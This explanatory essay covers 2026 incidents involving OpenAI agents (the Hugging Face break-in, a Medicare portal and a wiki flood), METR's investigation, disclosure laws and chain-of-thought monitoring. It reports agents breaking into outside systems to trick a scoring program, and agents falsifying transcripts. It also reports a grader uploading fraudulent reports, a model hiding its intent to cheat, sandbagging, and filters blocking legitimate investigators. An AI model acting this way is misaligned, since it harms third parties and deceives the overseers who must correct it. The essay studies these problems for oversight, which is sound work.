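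OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the break-in had affected its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 19 July an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity, and a day later OpenAI staff connected it to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

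OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first message to 12 May and says that an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, in late May. On 5 July the security team began investigating an outage that the agents had caused, but the May finding hadn't reached the leaders of that response, who didn't know about the message board. They repaired the affected system and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

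OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection. The credit it deserves for this is hard to judge, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and brought in outside forensic specialists. Somebody else might well have exposed the connection if OpenAI had stayed silent.

On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. Forlini points out that the report leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, contained more technical evidence.

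### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

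OpenAI chose the period the three investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded May, when the agents first exchanged messages, and the week after 13 July, when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part and how they reasoned and worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the investigators, lists what they could not assess, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

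These limits matter because, in its technical report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. METR thought one of these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important without disclosing it in the text. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. Readers can't check this, but they would have known if METR had objected.

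METR couldn't run the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems and could only ask for data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. When METR noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

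METR picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity in the main week. Random sampling is a good defence against selective disclosure because a company that wants to hold back an embarrassing transcript can't predict which messages an outsider will trace. It would fail only if the company had also altered the board's records.

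The investigators also admit in the report that they knew their findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but even unpaid investigators have a reason to be lenient when they depend on developers to invite them to the next case. Air-crash investigators don't have this problem because the law gives them access.

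Even on these terms, METR corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that they did it to get the answers to their test. METR found that they broke in mostly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

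### When only software can read the evidence

Nobody could have read all this evidence in six days. METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If the average transcript contained 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each, or about 65 years of full-time work for all of them. The evidence also included 1.2 million entries from the message board.

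METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data when drawing one chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One played down a plain case of deception, and when METR had a second agent review that assessment, the second agent thought the first might have been too harsh. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if Sol had.

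Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model that it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Investigators who depend on a developer's model can lose access when they need it most, and in some cases that developer will be the one under investigation.

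*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. When allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

These figures are less reassuring when misconduct is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of them, along with 495 that contain none. People then have to read 575 transcripts, of which about six in seven are false alarms, and the auditor still misses 20 transcripts that contain sandbagging.

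The same auditor can still estimate how common sandbagging is. It flagged 5.75% of the transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 0.75 points, and dividing by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates (0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75) gives 1%, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 4% on these transcripts, the same 5.75% flagged would mean that 2.3% contained sandbagging. Hall and Thompson likewise consider AI auditors very useful for measuring how often agents misbehave, but not yet suitable for catching nearly every case. Researchers told models to do most of the sandbagging in such tests, so real cases may look different.

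An AI auditor can also misbehave. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case from 6 October in which a model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Investigators could guard against this by planting known violations among the transcripts, as Rahman suggests for human monitors, and by reading some of the transcripts the auditor cleared.

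### OpenAI starts to publish its incidents

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective exposed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a German website for software developers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The pages had since disappeared, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history. They didn't need OpenAI's permission because the evidence was on someone else's website.

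OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the researchers published. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had mostly treated misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, as a research question, so it had written about it in research publications instead of reporting each case. That approach was reasonable while the agents could affect only their own tests, but by the summer of 2026 they were affecting other people's computers.

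On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing safety incidents, along with six examples. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The framework is voluntary, and Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself.

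By mid-October the list had grown to 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. An automated grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct.

A company that searches its old records and publishes the incidents it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search, so a longer list of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's agents behave worse than its competitors' agents. If customers, journalists and regulators judge developers by the number of incidents they admit, they penalise the honest ones. Independent discoveries would be a fairer basis for comparison, since the developer has less control over them. For example, OpenAI says that two outside testing partners found cases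 in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a test and reached the public internet.

### A late email to Australia

One of OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

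The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of old agent runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address the public can use to report security problems. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

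OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Word then took nine more days to pass through the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short early warning would have let the agency close the gap in its portal a month earlier, and would have contained almost nothing that OpenAI later had reason to correct.

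OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. The delay caused most of the damage to its reputation. The incident led to a government taskforce and strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

OpenAI took one day to go public about the Hugging Face attack, compared with the 29 days in the Australian case. Part of the difference is that the Hugging Face attack was much more serious. But Hugging Face had also announced its break-in, whereas nobody in Australia knew there was an incident to ask about. An obligation to notify matters most when the people affected don't already know about the incident.

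### Rivals test each other's models

Unlike Hugging Face, METR and the wiki researchers, Anthropic competes with OpenAI to sell frontier models. Rival developers have more expertise and computing power than most outside researchers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August.

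Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, a model designed to reason at length, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated dangerous requests, such as planning an attack. Most of the models from both companies flattered users too readily. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but OpenAI's reasoning models were better at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

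Both companies published criticism of a rival along with some praise, so neither was using the exercise simply as advertising. But the criticism carried little risk for either company, since by August each had released a newer model than the ones its rival had tested.

A competitor has an obvious reason to be harsh, but it also has less visible reasons to be lenient. Each company knows the other will publish a report on its models too, so if they expect many more rounds, they can trade leniency, like the two purchasing officers with evidence against each other. Both may also want to avoid findings so alarming that governments regulate the whole industry.

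Another weakness is that outside testers depend on the developer for access. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken its terms of use. OpenAI said this had nothing to do with the safety tests. Still, a developer can cut off a competitor's access, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

Researchers at both companies said they hoped to do more joint testing, but the exercise was a pilot and didn't commit either company to a second round. The companies would find it harder to be lenient with each other if a third party chose which models each one tested and when, and if independent testers repeated a random sample of the tests. Each company could still gain by finding a real fault in the other's models, and the independent testers might reveal a fault it had chosen to ignore.

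Rival testing can also make a company's models look worse than they are. Each company in the exchange had developed its tests largely on its own models and had already fixed many of the problems those tests revealed. But being tested in unfamiliar ways is also the main benefit of the exchange, because a developer's own tests are least likely to find problems the developer hasn't thought of.

### What the law requires

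As far as OpenAI's statements show, no AI law set the timetable for any of the disclosures described so far. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices match two such laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice for general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Law | What developers publish | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Largest fine |
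|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework | 72 hours | New York State | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Summaries of some safety documents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

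The deadlines apply only to certain incidents, and SB 53 covers four kinds. Three require that death, injury or a catastrophe has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack meets that definition. The Medicare break-in probably doesn't. If a model breaks into an organisation's systems, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn that organisation.

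The EU's code has a similar gap. It sets deadlines for serious security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a website full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. The EU's rules for these models also apply mainly to those that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 covers this case better because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

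The laws also differ in what happens after a report. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, while the EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. That is closer to the access METR would like, and the developer doesn't get to choose the questions. In the United States, giving investigators such powers would require new legislation. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills on frontier AI, is still a proposal.

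### The public or the regulator?

Brandeis thought it pointless to file information with a government office while keeping it from the people it affected. SB 53 makes safety frameworks public, in line with his view, but not incident reports. Those go to the state, are exempt from California's public-records law, and reach the public only in an anonymous annual summary, starting in 2027.

There is a good case for letting AI developers report in confidence. They are likely to report sooner and more openly if their reports won't immediately become public. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Confidential reports can also include details that would help attackers if published, such as an unrepaired security hole.

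But the events of 2026 mostly support publicity. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Because it announced the break-in, OpenAI could match the announcement with its own alert four days later. If Hugging Face had told only the police, OpenAI might have treated the alert as a purely internal problem. The wiki researchers also relied on a public record. The email to Services Australia shows that a government office may be slow to read what it receives.

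A developer could combine private notice with public disclosure by telling the victim and the regulator immediately, then publishing the technical details after the victim has made repairs. Companies already do this for ordinary software flaws. OpenAI did it for flaws its agents found in another company's software, informing the maker first.

Another objection is that published rules help people cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise the official emissions test, which followed a known pattern, and reduced their pollution only while it was running. To make cheating harder, the US tax authority keeps secret the formula it uses to select returns for audit. An AI developer that knows exactly which questions a regulator will ask can train its model to answer them well without making it safer in general.

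AI agents can exploit published rules. The agents in the Hugging Face case had read a public paper about the test they were taking and concluded that a scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. They spent most of their later effort trying to deceive that program. But the version of the test that OpenAI was using had no such check, so agents that already had a way to cheat could have submitted their answers and stopped. The agents did so much damage partly because they were wrong about the rules, so the case supports secrecy less than it first appears to.

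The most sensible approach is to publish what a test measures, who runs it and how each model did, but to keep the individual questions secret and change them often. Complete secrecy has drawbacks too, since people in Protte and Djawadi's experiment told larger lies to a machine when they didn't know its rules. An outside body should hold the secret questions, because a developer that sets its own secret test could make it easy.

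Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for breaking the promises in its own safety framework. A developer can avoid fines by keeping its promises, but it can also game the law by making vaguer ones. Publishing the frameworks helps, because anyone can compare one year's version with the next and see which commitments have disappeared.

### Do developers disclose what they promise?

OpenAI kept several promises during the 2026 incidents. In July it promised a technical report within weeks, and it published one on 26 August. It said that METR would publish the terms of its investigation, and METR did. On 5 September it promised a framework for disclosing incidents, which appeared 11 days later. But OpenAI made all these promises in public, shortly after an embarrassing discovery, while journalists were waiting for the results, so its record here is weak evidence of how developers behave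 when nobody is paying attention.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the US government. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting the files that contain their models, the companies averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The scores rely on public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero. This is a fair way to score promises meant to reassure the public, but a low score doesn't establish that a company's security was poor.

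The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The companies and criteria changed between the two years, so any real decline was smaller. Still, an average of 40 means that developers leave most of the index's questions unanswered.

These sanctions are weaker than those Chrome can impose on a certificate authority. A developer with a low score loses little, because customers mostly choose a model by its abilities and price. Fines are also small relative to a frontier developer's revenue, except in Europe, where a fine of 3% of turnover could exceed a billion dollars for the largest developers.

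### Records that agents may learn to hide from

Disclosure laws and outside investigators both rely on records to show what the agent was really doing. Much of the evidence in the Hugging Face case came from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. METR could explain why agents joined the attack because the agents had written down their reasons.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading developers and other institutions warned that people might lose the ability to monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning. A developer could train a model to look well behaved in that reasoning, or build one that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. OpenAI's researchers had already seen the first happen in an experiment where they penalised a model for writing that it meant to cheat. The model learned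 to cheat without writing that it meant to.

The 2026 incidents contain early signs of concealment. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were obvious experiments, and Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were trying to fool the scoring program, but the falsified parts would also mislead anyone who read the record later. Separately, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used notes during training to instruct its future self to be open about problems "only if asked".

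OpenAI has responded by spending much more on software that monitors its agents' reasoning. This should help it notice an attack sooner than it did in July. It also makes it tempting to train the next model on the alarms, and that model would then trigger fewer of them whether or not it behaved better. Outsiders can't tell from a published count of incidents whether a model's behaviour has improved or it has only learned to avoid triggering alarms. They would need to know whether the developer had trained the model on the monitor's output, and METR's terms in August did not let it investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour.
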